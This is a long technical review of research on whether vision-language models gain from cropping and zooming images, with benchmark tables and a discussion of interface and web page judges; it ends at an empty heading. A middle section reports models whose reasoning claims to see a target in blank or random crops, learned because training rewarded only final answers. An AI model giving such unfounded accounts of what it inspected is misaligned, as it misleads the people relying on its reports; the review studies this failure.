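Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, withheld the crops that a model requested. With their method, TextCall, the model still states what to inspect and writes code with the region's coordinates, but it receives only a short note that the image was skipped. The original image stays in its input throughout.

The model works this way both in training and in use. Earlier experiments removed crops only after training, which leaves room for doubt, since a model trained with crops may do badly without them simply because the input is unfamiliar.

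Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples of tool use, once with returned crops and once with TextCall. They also tested the untrained model, which answered directly without calling a tool:

| Test | Trained with crops | Trained with TextCall | Untrained, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 78.53% | 78.01% | 80.63% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 69.25% | 73.12% | 71.25% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 64.38% | 67.50% | 68.62% |
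| MMStar (general questions) | 61.33% | 62.73% | 62.80% |
| CV-Bench 2D (spatial questions) | 73.37% | 72.32% | 75.45% |
| CV-Bench 3D (spatial questions) | 72.17% | 73.67% | 84.83% |
| Mean | 69.84% | 71.23% | 73.93% |

On V*, the two trained models differ by one question out of 191, and over all six tests the mean is 1.39 points higher without crops. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before it receives a crop, and that the crop is redundant on tests like these.

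The last column weakens the claim about the text. The untrained model has a higher mean than either trained model when it answers directly. Training improved only on the untrained model's results with the tool, where it scored 62.83% on V*, apparently because it handled the tool-call format badly. TextCall shows that a model can recover from these poor results without seeing any crops. It can't show that writing about a region is as good as seeing it enlarged, because the crops in this experiment were no better than a direct answer.

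### Which part of the text matters?

To find out which parts of the text help, Shao and colleagues trained four versions of TextCall on 9,500 examples and averaged each version's scores on three tests. The complete text scored 73.1%, compared with 66.3% for reasoning without the crop code and 61.8% for crop code without reasoning. They infer that the reasoning identifies what to look for and the code links it to a location.

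But a version with neither reasoning nor code scored 71.6%, and on V* it beat the version with the complete text by 79.1% to 77.0%. Shao and colleagues explain this as the model falling back on its original ability to answer directly. That seems right, but much of the score with the complete text may come from the same ability.

The coordinates made little difference to the scores. In another experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B learned from examples with correct coordinates, coordinates shuffled between examples, or no coordinates, and then answered questions directly. Its mean score over four tests was 78.3% with correct coordinates, 78.6% with shuffled ones and 77.9% with none. Shao and colleagues suggest that writing coordinates cues the model to settle on a region before reasoning further, but the results are equally compatible with the model ignoring the coordinates.

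They also asked Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 of the training questions. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the original image, and 73.1% with no image but with the text that preceded the first crop. With both the image and the text, it reached 79.4%. The text alone helped nearly as much as the image, but whoever wrote it had seen the image and may have described the answer. The researchers searched the crop code for the answer's exact wording and found it in only 5 of the 1,000 examples, but they didn't search the reasoning next to the code, where a description is more likely.

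### Earlier evidence and the limits of TextCall

Shao and colleagues cite similar earlier findings. By their account, replacing returned crops with noise lowered accuracy on V* by only 0.52 points, again one question, while corrupting the written reasoning lowered it by about 13 points. Another group found that only 57% of the returned crops contained the target. A third attributed more than 70% of the improvement from reinforcement learning with a zoom tool to the model's own ability rather than to the tool.

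Their survey also includes results that favour crops. The developers of DeepEyes, an open model trained to crop, reported that reasoning with crops beat text-only reasoning by 11.8 points on HR-Bench 8K. In another system, separate calls to the model inspect the crops and return only text, which worked better than putting the crops into the main model's input. Tao and colleagues' tile readers work similarly. In such systems the main model receives no crops, but its answer still depends on a model that has seen them.

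TextCall's evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, one collection of training examples and one training run per version. Shao and colleagues recommend returning crops for fine visual differences that are hard to put into words, and suggest testing slight variations in a curve or small alignment offsets. These are similar to interface flaws such as a wrong corner radius or a misaligned label.

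The size limit for images in these tests isn't stated, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The model uses one visual token for each 28 × 28 pixel area, so an average V* photograph needs about 4,500 tokens and a 7,680 × 4,320 image from HR-Bench 8K needs about 42,000. If the limit was between those figures, the software would shrink the HR-Bench 8K images but not the average V* photograph, and crops would restore the lost detail. But the model with crops scored 3.1 points lower than TextCall on HR-Bench 8K. If the software did shrink those images, the model either chose poor crops or made little use of good ones.

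### A loss on relative positions

Training with crops raised the overall V* score in tool-use mode from 62.83% to 78.53%, but accuracy on questions about the relative position of two objects fell from 71.05% to 57.89%, or ten fewer correct answers on the 76 questions of this type. The published scores imply that the trained model got 106 of the other 115 questions right.

Separate crops could well cause such a loss. If one crop shows a telephone and another shows a lamp, neither shows which is on the left, and the model has to work it out from coordinates or return to the full image. But Shao and colleagues give no matching figure for TextCall, so the loss may come from the tool-call training rather than the crops. The CV-Bench 3D scores support this second explanation. Accuracy was 12.7 points lower after training with crops, and 11.2 points lower after training without them, than when the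 untrained model answered directly.

Whatever its cause, the loss matters for page-level flaws. A developer who trains a judge to zoom should test page-level flaws separately, because a gain on small flaws could hide a loss on page-level ones in the overall score.

### What models report about a blank crop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether models read the crops they request. They let three open models work on V* until the first tool call, then replaced the returned crop. The substitute was a correct crop of the target, a random crop without it, or a plain grey or black image. Another model then judged whether the next piece of reasoning claimed to see the target. All three models, and the researchers' own FaithTwI, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in the TextCall experiments:

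| Model | Denies the target in a correct crop | Claims to see it in a random crop | Claims to see it in a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Neither model's comments depended much on what the crop showed. DeepEyes's comments almost always described the target as visible, even in a black image. CodeV's nearly always described it as not visible, although training had rewarded CodeV for cropping the correct region.

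This would be a serious fault in a judge that uses a second look to check possible flaws. Suppose it flags a label as possibly clipped and requests a close crop. If it behaved like DeepEyes, it would confirm the flaw whatever the crop showed, so the check would remove no false alarms. A judge that behaved like CodeV would withdraw most of its correct reports. The experiment doesn't measure how often a wrong remark leads to a wrong final answer, and Zhao and colleagues make no claim about it.

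They also compared the three models' accuracy with and without the zoom tool. On V*, DeepEyes was 2.0 points worse with the tool, while PixelReasoner and CodeV were 2.6 and 2.9 points better. On the two versions of HR-Bench, the tool's effect ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.2. Wei and colleagues had found that DeepEyes was 4.4 points better on V* with its tool, so the direction of such a small effect can change with the test settings.

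To see how this behaviour develops, Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of DeepEyes. Its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, even though it was trained with the tool. During training, the share of crops without the target for which its output said the target was visible rose from 51.7% to 100%. Their explanation is that many training questions don't require zooming. The reward depends on the final answer, so a model that can already answer from the full image gets the reward whether or not it uses the crop.

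### Right answers from wrong crops

A model can also choose the wrong region without affecting its score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViEBench, a test of 200 questions in which experts marked the evidence for each answer. The marked area covers less than 1% of the image on average. A crop counts as correct if it contains more than half of the evidence, or if the evidence fills more than half of the crop.

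On the 100 questions that only require seeing a detail, DeepEyes answered 79% correctly, but for nearly half of those correct answers it had not cropped the evidence. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 81% correctly and relied more on cropping the right region. It was right about 95% of the time when it cropped the evidence and 36% of the time when it didn't. Some of this difference may be because details that are easy to find are also easy to recognise.

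The other 100 questions also require knowledge or several steps of reasoning. On 28% of them, Mini-o3, another open model with a zoom tool, cropped the correct region but answered incorrectly. A model looking for flaws can fail in the same way, as with ScreenProof's foreign icons.

### Teaching a model to use its crops

If models ignore crops because the training questions don't require them, one remedy is to train on questions that do. Zhao and colleagues generated questions about objects no larger than 64 × 64 pixels and stored a correct crop for each. During training, they repeatedly tested the current model on the full image, with and without the correct crop. A question entered the next round only if the crop raised the model's accuracy by a set margin, so the selection changed as the model improved.

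Only 22.6% of the questions they checked passed this test. For the rest, the model either didn't need the crop or couldn't answer much better with it, even though the questions were about tiny objects. In ordinary sets of questions about photographs, careful use of a crop may help with an even smaller share.

Three additions shaped how the model used the tool:

- **Worked examples.** Before reinforcement learning, the model studied 1,000 examples. In some, the first crop misses the target, and the model says so and tries another region. Without this stage, the trained model claimed to see the target in 96.3% of random crops, compared with 2.2% for the full method.
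- **A reward for answering directly.** The model earned extra reward for a correct answer without the tool if it could already answer the question reliably that way. This made its results without the tool a better guide to which questions need a crop.
- **Unanswerable questions.** Software blurred or covered the evidence in some images, and the correct response was that nobody could tell. Without these questions, accuracy on HaloQuest, a test of whether models invent things, fell from 70.7% to 31.7%.

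Unanswerable questions are the closest equivalent here to clean pages in a flaw test, because they reward the model for reporting that it found nothing. To keep the model from treating visible edits as a sign that a question has no answer, Zhao and colleagues made the same edits to other images, but in places that left their questions answerable.

The tool's effect reversed during training. On HR-Bench 8K, the model initially scored 68.8% without the tool and 62.4% with it, so zooming lowered its score by 6.4 points. By the end, it scored 71.5% without the tool and 77.3% with it. A separate model trained on the same questions without a tool reached 70.6%. On V*, FaithTwI scored 90.1% and the model trained without a tool scored 86.9%, a difference of about six questions.

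The larger gain on HR-Bench 8K fits the idea that crops help most where they restore pixels lost to downscaling. Zhao and colleagues capped each image at 10,240 visual tokens, which leaves an average V* photograph at full size but shrinks a 7,680 × 4,320 image to about half its width and height. The smaller gain on V* suggests that crops can also help when no pixels were lost.

FaithTwI also beat the 7-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues had trained to work without zooming, by 77.3% to 73.3% on HR-Bench 8K and 56.8% to 55.6% on ZoomBench. Both models started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B but were trained on different questions, so the crops may account for only part of the difference.

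Choosing regions is a separate skill that training can improve. In *LogT*, Fu, You and colleagues (2026) wrote 7,100 training examples that follow the way a person might search. For a question about a person's backpack, the model first finds the person and then the backpack. When the question gives no such clue, it divides the scene into parts and searches them in turn.

After training on these examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B zoomed in on the target at least once in 72% of the V* responses that needed the tool. Reinforcement learning raised this to 94%. Accuracy on V* rose much less, from 87.4% to 92.2%. The model had evidently answered many questions correctly without a good crop, so better crops couldn't help much on those.

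### Good crops and self-chosen crops

The ZoomBench and TextCall results are compatible because they measure different things. ZoomBench gives the model a correct crop, while a model with a zoom tool has to recognise that it needs a closer look, choose the right region and read the crop. TextCall's comparison includes failures at any of these steps, as well as questions that never required zooming. Tao and colleagues' training experiment lies between the two, because their model did much better when they replaced the region it had chosen with the correct one.

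This favours letting software choose the regions a judge inspects. Software can cut the screenshot into fixed tiles or use the page's layout to crop every button. The model then only has to read the images it receives, though it must still base its verdict on them.

The questions in ZoomBench and TextCall name their target. "What colour is the woman's handbag?" already contains most of the text a model needs to write before it crops. A judge looking for flaws in a screenshot has to choose an element and a property itself before it can write "check the corners of the lower-left button". Choosing and writing down what to check might be enough, without a crop, to make it notice a fault in a full-size screenshot. It can't help the judge see a one-pixel gap that disappeared when software shrank the page.

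An experiment on a zooming judge therefore needs a version in which the judge makes the same requests but gets no crops. Shao and colleagues recommend this control for all systems of this kind. If the judge finds as many flaws without the crops, the benefit comes from the checklist it writes for itself, and prompting it to write one would be enough.

A second control is easy to run when faults are written into a page's code, because both the clean and faulty versions exist. When the judge zooms in on a label it has judged to be clipped, software can return the same rectangle from the clean page. A judge that uses the crop should then withdraw its report of clipping. If it still describes a missing last word, it is repeating its initial judgment.

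## Interface critics and repair agents that crop before they decide

The most direct test of zooming would give one judge the same interface screenshots with and without crops, then count the faults it finds and the clean pages it flags. A brief search of arXiv in December 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. Even the half of this test without crops is new. When Sun and colleagues published ScreenProof in November 2026, they knew of no earlier work that located elements inconsistent with the rest of their page, without a reference design, and also counted false alarms on clean pages.

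The closest evidence comes from systems that inspect part of an image as a step in another task. *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (Duan, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) enlarges part of a phone screenshot to check comments on its design. *FailureMem* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a repair agent, crops the screenshots in bug reports, and *Zoom-IQA* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) crops photographs before rating their quality. Two other systems work from the full screenshot. *AutoGUIWorld* (Hunyuan AI Data Team, 2026) marks a region on it, while *Minuku* (Hu, Liu and colleagues) checks for display faults without singling out any region.

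| System | Images | Who chooses the region | What the last step receives | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Phone screenshots | The model, from a comment it has already written | Screenshot, enlarged patch and comment | Expert ratings, box overlap |
| Ma and colleagues | Screenshots in bug reports | The repair agent | Bug report, code, and any crops or marked screenshots | Share of bugs fixed |
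| Liang and colleagues | Photographs | The rating model | Photograph, crop and first answer | Correlation with human ratings |
| *AutoGUIWorld* | Generated screenshots | A planner names the target and another model locates it | Marked copy of the screenshot, for quality checks | Success of agents trained on the images |
| Hu and colleagues | Phone screenshots | Nobody | Screenshot only | Recall, false alarms |

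### A comment first, then an enlarged patch

Duan and colleagues wanted a model to comment on a phone screen as a designer would, and to draw a box around the part that each comment is about. Their system splits the work into separate model calls:

1. The model reads the full screenshot and a set of design guidelines, and writes a list of comments.
2. A second call removes comments that look wrong.
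3. For each remaining comment, the model draws a box on a copy of the screenshot with coordinates marked along its edges.
4. Software cuts out an enlarged patch around the box, with some margin, and outlines the box in blue. The model sees the patch and the full screenshot, and either accepts the box or moves it. This step can repeat.
5. Another call uses the patch and the full screenshot to judge the comment and the box. It keeps the pair if both are right and discards it if both are wrong. If only one is wrong, that one goes back for revision.

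The margin and the full screenshot preserve the context that a tight crop would lose. But the model sees the first patch only after it has written its comments. A flaw missing from that first list gets no patch of its own, and can enter the results only if the model happens to rewrite a comment about the same region. The patches therefore help the model check flaws it already suspects, but do little to help it find new ones.

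To measure the boxes, Duan and colleagues gave the system comments by human designers and compared its boxes with the designers' own. The table shows the average overlap (IoU):

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.120 | 0.233 |
| Coordinates marked on the screenshot | 0.180 | 0.249 |
| The same, with worked examples | 0.267 | 0.319 |
| Then a patch, without examples of refinement | 0.279 | 0.319 |
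| Then a patch, with examples of refinement | 0.357 | 0.345 |

Without examples, the patch made no difference to GPT-4o, which accepted every box it had drawn. Each example starts with a correct box that software has shifted at random, then shows the box moving back in smaller and smaller steps. The examples may have taught the models how to use the patch, or only that a first box is usually wrong. The study didn't test refinement with the same examples but no patch, which would separate these explanations.

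Most of the improvement in the comments came before the steps that used patches. Duan and colleagues scored each comment by how close its meaning was to the most similar comment designers had written for the same screen. Gemini's average rose from 0.651 to 0.694 when the second call removed weak comments, and the later steps with patches raised it only to 0.702. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.680 to 0.692 and then to 0.701.

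Eighteen design experts also rated Gemini's comments on 33 screens, with three experts per screen. The average rating was 0.45 for an earlier system without filtering or patches, 0.47 for the full system and 0.56 for comments by human designers. The experts preferred the full system's set of comments to the earlier system's 58% of the time, and to the human set 38% of the time. They often disagreed about individual comments (Fleiss' kappa was 0.22, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement). With only 33 screens, the 0.02 difference between the two systems could easily be chance, and any real gain would reflect the filter as well as the patches.

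These ratings resemble precision, because the experts judged only the comments they were shown. The study had no complete list of each screen's flaws, so it couldn't measure recall. It also included no clean screens. The system discarded some valid comments. On one screen, it removed the only correct comment and kept a wrong one, although it improved the wrong comment's box.

When the page's code is available, software can correct the model's box without another look at the screenshot, by replacing it with the exact rectangle of the page element that matches it most closely. Duan and colleagues show examples in which this clearly improved the boxes, but they don't report an average improvement.

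### Cropping the screenshot in a bug report

The repair agent built by Ma and colleagues receives a bug report from a JavaScript project, often with a screenshot, and has to write a code change that passes the project's tests. It first picks the relevant files and functions without using any tools. Then it enters a loop in which it can call one tool per turn:

- The crop tool takes the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners. Software trims the rectangle to the edges of the image, cuts it out and adds it to the next message.
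- A second visual tool draws a red box on a copy of the full screenshot, with an optional label.
- A shell lets the agent read and search the project's files.

Ma and colleagues intended the crop tool for details such as a border 1 pixel too thick. But the steps they describe don't include enlarging the crop, so at best it is at the screenshot's original scale. They also don't describe converting coordinates, so if a provider shrinks a long screenshot before passing it to the model, the crop may show the wrong part of the page.

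With GPT-5.1, the visual tools raised the share of fixed bugs slightly:

| Version | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Basic workflow | 28.6% |
| With the two visual tools | 30.0% |
| With the shell | 30.2% |
| With lessons from earlier failed repairs | 30.9% |
| With all of these | 33.1% |

The test has 517 bugs, so the visual tools account for about seven more repairs. That is a small margin, because two similar baselines differ by more than half that amount. The basic workflow imitates an earlier system, GUIRepair, which fixed 29.4% of the bugs when Ma and colleagues ran it with the same model.

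The experiment doesn't separate cropping from the red box, since every version has either both tools or neither. The tool loop also gives the agent extra turns to reason, which may account for some of the gain. The three improvements measured separately add up to 5.3 points, but the full system gained only 4.5, so crops may add less when the agent also has the shell and the lessons. Removing only the crop tool from the full system would show how much crops add there.

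Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to preserving detail. They found that the basic version often invented properties of page elements when it worked from shrunken full-page screenshots, and that the visual tools reduced this problem. This fits the case for cropping long pages, but they don't say how many of the repairs were due to this reduction.

In one repair, a navigation menu had blank rows where items without icons should have shown their labels. The agent cropped the sidebar, confirmed which rows were blank and changed five files, whereas GUIRepair changed one and failed the tests. The agent probably didn't need the crop to discover the fault, because the bug report had already described the blank rows. Two lessons from earlier repairs had also pointed it towards the right kind of fix.

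A judge that inspects a page has no bug report to guide its first crop. The repair test also includes no clean pages, so it can't measure false alarms. The agent crops only the screenshots that came with the report, so its crops can't reveal a flaw that the repair introduces.

### Telling a model to zoom

A developer can also write "zoom into every label" in a judge's prompt without providing a crop tool. The instruction may still work as a checklist, but the judge gets no new visual tokens, so it has no closer view even if it writes that one confirms a clipped label.

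Marking a region of the screenshot is a middle option between telling a model where to look and cropping. *AutoGUIWorld* uses marking when making training data for agents that operate computers. An image generator draws a screenshot and then edits it repeatedly to show the result of each planned action, so nobody has to install or run the application shown. When an action involves a click, a separate model locates the target, and software marks it on a copy of the full screenshot for quality inspection. The unmarked screenshot goes into the training data.

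The mark leaves the target's surroundings in view, which helps reveal errors that the generator can make outside the target. For example, the document behind a dialog should stay the same when the dialog opens, and a crop of the dialog would hide any change to the document. But a mark on the full screenshot adds no detail to the letters of a misspelt word in a small menu.

The process produced 79,266 training examples after filtering. Training the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on them raised its average score on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, from 33.0% to 40.8%. This gain reflects the planning, image generation and filtering together, so it does not measure how well the quality checks find small flaws.

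Developers can tell from the logs which kind of system they have. If a judge has a working crop tool, each crop request adds a new image to the model's input, as in the repair agent's loop. If the log contains only the original screenshot and a claim to have zoomed in, the judge was instructed to zoom but had no working tool for it.

### From a crop to a score

Many interface judges return a score instead of a list of faults. Liang and colleagues show how a crop can affect such a score, although their model rates the technical quality of photographs. The model first describes the visible problems and gives a provisional rating. It then either stops or names a region where its assessment is uncertain. Software crops that region, and the model bases its final rating on the photograph, the crop and its first answer.

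In one example, the model first rated a blurred photograph of an approaching car 2.98. After inspecting a crop that covered about a third of the photograph, it lowered the rating to 2.89, closer to the average human rating of 2.84. Blur is easy to judge in an area that large, but cropping a web page to a third of its size would hardly make two touching letters easier to see.

On KonIQ, a collection of photographs with human ratings, Zoom-IQA's ratings had a correlation of 0.938 with the human ones. Q-Insight, which reasons in words without crops, reached 0.918, and DeQA-Score, which gives a score without reasoning or crops, reached 0.953. Zoom-IQA had a higher correlation than DeQA-Score on four of seven collections and a lower one on the other three. A model can evidently match human scores well without inspecting regions.

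Liang and colleagues removed several parts of the training to see what each contributed, but they didn't test the model without crops. After the first stage of training, which taught the model to request crops, its correlation on KonIQ was only 0.836, so having a crop tool was not enough to produce a good score. Reinforcement learning accounted for the rest of the improvement.

The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the correct format, giving ratings close to the human ones and ranking photographs correctly, but not for choosing an informative region or describing the crop accurately. Zhao and colleagues blamed a similar reward when models described objects in blank crops, so this model could make the same error.

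The researchers checked whether the image mattered when they prepared the first-stage examples, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. They gave Gemini its own reasoning with and without the photograph, and discarded an example if the two answers were nearly the same. A developer could adapt this check to an interface judge by rerunning the judge's final decision with the notes from the first look but without the crop. The crops contribute little if the decision rarely changes.

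Zoom-IQA's descriptions did improve on those of the models without crops, according to two AI evaluators that rated accuracy from 1 to 9. On KonIQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Zoom-IQA 8.72 and the best model without crops 7.29, while GPT-5 mini gave them 6.93 and 6.10. Gemini's scores may have been biased towards text resembling its own, since a related model had written the training examples, but GPT-5 mini also scored Zoom-IQA higher, by a smaller margin. The training examples also followed a fixed structure that named specific regions, which could improve a description even without a crop.

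An overall score is a weak test of whether zooming helps a judge find flaws in an interface. The judge's score can move closer to the human average without the judge finding another flaw, and one clipped label may barely change the score of a good page. Testing whether a crop revealed anything requires a list of faults with their locations.

### Fewer false alarms without crops

Hu and colleagues presented Minuku at the software-engineering conference ASE in 2025. It detects clipped elements, elements that cover one another and unintended blank areas in the apps of the Chinese company Meituan. It uses marked regions only to prepare its training data. Software draws a red box around each artificial fault, a vision-language model explains what is wrong there, and three of the researchers check the explanations. The finished detector receives the whole screenshot without a box or crop.

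The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on just 296 screenshots, then tested it on 180 faulty and 120 clean ones:

| Detector | Faulty screenshots recognised | Clean screenshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| The same model after supervised training | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Minuku, after reinforcement learning as well | 71.1% | 10.0% |

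Reinforcement learning removed most of the false alarms but lowered recall by 14.5 points. A crop-based check would have to compete with this kind of training. As in the OwlEye test, though, the faults affect whole elements, and the detector doesn't have to locate them.

A model can also flag a real fault but explain it wrongly. On 25 real faults from Meituan's records, Minuku recognised 20 and explained 14 of them correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised all 25 and explained 18 correctly, but it also flagged 74% of the normal screenshots. If software had cropped the places named in the wrong explanations, the crops might have shown elements without faults, and the judge might then have withdrawn a correct warning. A second check should therefore look beyond the place named in the first report before clearing a page.

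In its first large deployment, Minuku checked 4,336 pages on older phones and flagged 260. Thirty had clear display faults, and 139 looked wrong because of abnormal data in the test environment. A crop wouldn't remove those 139 reports, because it would show the same blank area or test marker. It could remove some of the remaining 91, which Hu and colleagues counted as false positives. But some of the 91 may have had flaws too slight to matter, and an enlarged view could lead the judge to confirm them.

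A second judge can also reduce false alarms without cropping. Sun and colleagues ran ProofJudge first and sent only the pages it flagged to gpt-6.1-sol. The share of clean pages that gpt-6.1-sol flagged fell from 38% to 1% for real screenshots and from 36% to 4% for generated ones. Precision rose from 25% to 36%, but recall fell from 37% to 28% because the faulty pages that ProofJudge passed never reached gpt-6.1-sol.

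### Running the missing test

ScreenProof's public pages could support the missing comparison. One version of the judge would get the full screenshot in a single call, and another would also get crops. A third would get the full screenshot again in a second call with the same instructions, since an extra call may help by itself. Withholding or substituting crops, as proposed for the TextCall experiments, could then show whether the judge uses them.

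Testing on the same pages would show whether cropping makes a judge miss page-level flaws. The main test includes 65 pages with reordered sections and 44 with a missing item. Researchers should score these pages separately from those with small flaws such as touching letters, which most single-look judges could get much better at detecting.

The number of clean pages limits how small a change the test can detect. Suppose crops cause the judge to flag 12 of the 120 clean real screenshots that it had passed, and to pass 4 that it had flagged. The false alarm rate rises by almost 7 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The 487 clean generated pages would allow a more precise estimate.

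Sun and colleagues had three AI judges look for faults on 75 clean generated pages, and on 13 of them at least two judges drew a box around the same place. On 6 others, the only complaint was a clipped last column in a row that scrolls sideways. Designers often do this deliberately to show that the row continues, so the researchers still counted these pages as clean. A judge that sees only a tight crop of the last column can't tell this scroll hint from a card clipped by mistake.

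## Web page judges that combine the whole page with its sections

A tight crop can make a deliberate scroll hint look like a fault. It can also make a faulty page look correct, because each section may look fine on its own even if the sections don't match each other. Some recent evaluators of generated web pages therefore give the judge both the whole page and its sections, or add measurements taken from the rendered page.

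### What each tile hides

Suppose a web page of 1,440 × 6,000 pixels has three sections, each 2,000 pixels tall. Software cuts the page at the section boundaries and gives each section to a separate reader:

| Section | Left edge of heading | Left edge of text | Left edge of button | Reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 pixels | 24 pixels | 24 pixels | Aligned |
| Second | 24 pixels | 24 pixels | 24 pixels | Aligned |
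| Third | 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 16 pixels | Aligned |

Each of the three readers judges its own tile correctly. A 16-pixel margin is as ordinary as a 24-pixel one, so the third reader has no reason to flag it. The flaw is the 8-pixel difference between sections, which no single tile shows.

The whole-page view includes the uneven margins, but at a smaller size. With a 2,000-pixel limit, the margins shrink to 8, 8 and 5.3 pixels, so the judge has to detect a difference of 2.7 pixels.

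Where software cuts the page also matters. If it cuts the page into four equal tiles of 1,500 pixels, the third tile runs from 3,000 to 4,500. That tile shows the end of the second section above the start of the third, so the step is visible. Cutting at section boundaries avoids slicing buttons in half, but then no tile shows the step. A small overlap may not help. If every section has 96 pixels of blank space at its top and bottom, extending each tile by 100 pixels adds only 4 pixels of the neighbouring section's content.

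Tiles can also hide faults in visual hierarchy, the order of importance that a page gives its parts through size, weight and colour. Suppose the page title is 40 pixels high and a newsletter sign-up in the last section has a 48-pixel heading. Each tile shows a large heading above smaller text, which looks fine. The newsletter looks more important than the title only when the whole page is visible. The reduced view is enough to show this fault, since the two headings are still about 13 and 16 pixels high.

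Differences between repeated cards are harder to find. Suppose each section contains one card of the same kind, with a corner radius of 16 pixels in the first two sections and 12 in the third. Each reader sees only one card, whose four corners match, so it can't detect the difference. The judge can compare the cards in the whole-page view, but at a reduced size. A rounded corner cuts off about 0.41 times its radius along the diagonal, which is 6.6 pixels for the larger radius and 5.0 for the smaller. The reduction shrinks the difference between them to about half a pixel. To find this fault, the judge needs the three cards side by side at full size.

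### Edges in page coordinates

Tile readers could report measurements as well as verdicts. Each reader would list the edges of the main elements in its tile, and software would convert them to page coordinates by adding the tile's position. The third tile starts 4,000 pixels down, so a heading at (16, 96) in the tile is at (16, 4,096) on the page. Software can then combine the reports and use a simple rule to detect that the left edges are at 24, 24 and 16 pixels.

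The same method measures vertical gaps that a cut has split. If the last button in the first section ends at pixel 1,904 and the second section's heading starts 96 pixels into its tile, at pixel 2,096, the gap is 192 pixels. Software can then compare this gap with the one before the third section. This is safer than having a model compare them, because the model that Shao and colleagues trained with crops lost accuracy on questions about relative position.

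Each reader's measurement error must be below 4 pixels to reliably tell 16 pixels from 24, and below 1 pixel to detect a difference of 2. If the page's code is available, the browser can supply exact edges, so the readers don't have to estimate them.

Edges alone don't reveal the odd card, because its rectangle can be the same size as the others. Readers could also report corner radius, colour and font size, but a developer would have to choose the list of properties in advance. These measurements also don't show which elements should match. A designer may indent a quotation or run a photograph to the edge of the screen on purpose. Hierarchy also depends on meaning, and comparing font sizes doesn't show that a newsletter matters less than the page title. A judge still needs the whole-page view to decide which differences are faults.

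### Full pages with 900-pixel views

*OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written workflow instructions, called skills, help AI agents build things such as websites and reports. A vision-language model, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, rated the visual quality of the results. The researchers found that full-page screenshots alone often lost fine detail to compression, so their web judge receives a full-page screenshot followed by views 900 pixels high, taken from top to bottom. A page 6,000 pixels high needs seven such views. The report judge gets the same combination.

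The web prompt warns the judge that cuts between the smaller views are artefacts of the screenshots. This should prevent some false reports of clipped buttons, and the judge can check any doubtful case against the full page.

The judge combines all its observations into one rating from 1 to 5 without using a formula. The top rating requires consistent grid alignment and balanced spacing, while a 4 allows one section with slightly uneven spacing. A page with margins of 24, 24 and 16 pixels could therefore still score 4, even if the judge detected the uneven margin.

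For presentations, by contrast, the same study's judge rates visual design one slide at a time, although one criterion is whether the slide matches the style of the whole deck. If one title sits 16 pixels further left than the others, the judge has no other slide to compare it with.

To check the ratings, four researchers in natural language processing marked the judge's verdicts on a sample drawn from 100 tasks, from 1 (unreasonable score) to 3 (reasonable score and explanation). The mean was 2.86, all four gave the same mark in 75.0% of cases, and about 6% of the marks were 1. These figures cover all five kinds of task, so agreement on web pages could be higher or lower. The researchers also saw the judge's score before assessing it, which makes agreement easier than scoring the page independently. They could accept a verdict as reasonable even if it missed a small flaw.

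### Section data and component scores

*WebGen-V Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the page into sections before a model evaluates or revises it. Each section has its own screenshot, text, image files and structured metadata. The researchers argue that full-page screenshots and long HTML files limit fine-grained evaluation.

They found that one round of revision based on section data gave better pages than one based on a full-page screenshot and the complete HTML. This supports using sections for repair, but both the pictures and the organisation of the text changed, so smaller pictures may not be the reason. The result is also about the quality of the revised pages, not how many faults a judge found. A judge that scores each section separately would still miss the uneven margins unless something else compared the sections.

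In *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build websites from prototypes, which are pictures of the intended design. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the full prototype and a full screenshot of the finished page. It divides the page into functional blocks and scores each one 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The page score is the average of the block scores, with no separate score for the page as a whole.

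Each block's score depends partly on its position. A perfect score requires an exact match, and a score of 0.75 allows a misalignment of less than 2 pixels. The judge can't reliably measure differences that small on a long page if the provider has shrunk the image.

Averaging also gives very different weight to different faults. If the only fault on a page of ten blocks is a slightly clipped label that lowers one block to 0.75, the page scores 0.975. But if the only fault is that the first block is 60 pixels too tall, all nine later blocks are 60 pixels too low, and a judge that applies the position rule literally might give each of them 0.5. If the first block also gets 0.5, this single error lowers the page's score to 0.5.

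Taller and denser prototypes received lower scores, which He and colleagues attribute to the coding agents' difficulty with complex images. That explanation is plausible, but the scoring could also contribute, since a taller page has more blocks below any given shift and loses more detail when software shrinks it.

On 100 prototypes, the judge's rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.66 with human rankings, where 1 means identical order. The median was 0.80, so agreement must have been poor on a minority of prototypes. The correlation between human annotators was 0.78. Four judge models ranked four coding systems in the same order, although their absolute scores differed. This supports using the test to compare systems, but judges that agree on a ranking can still overlook the same small flaws.

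### Browser measurements and the lowest score

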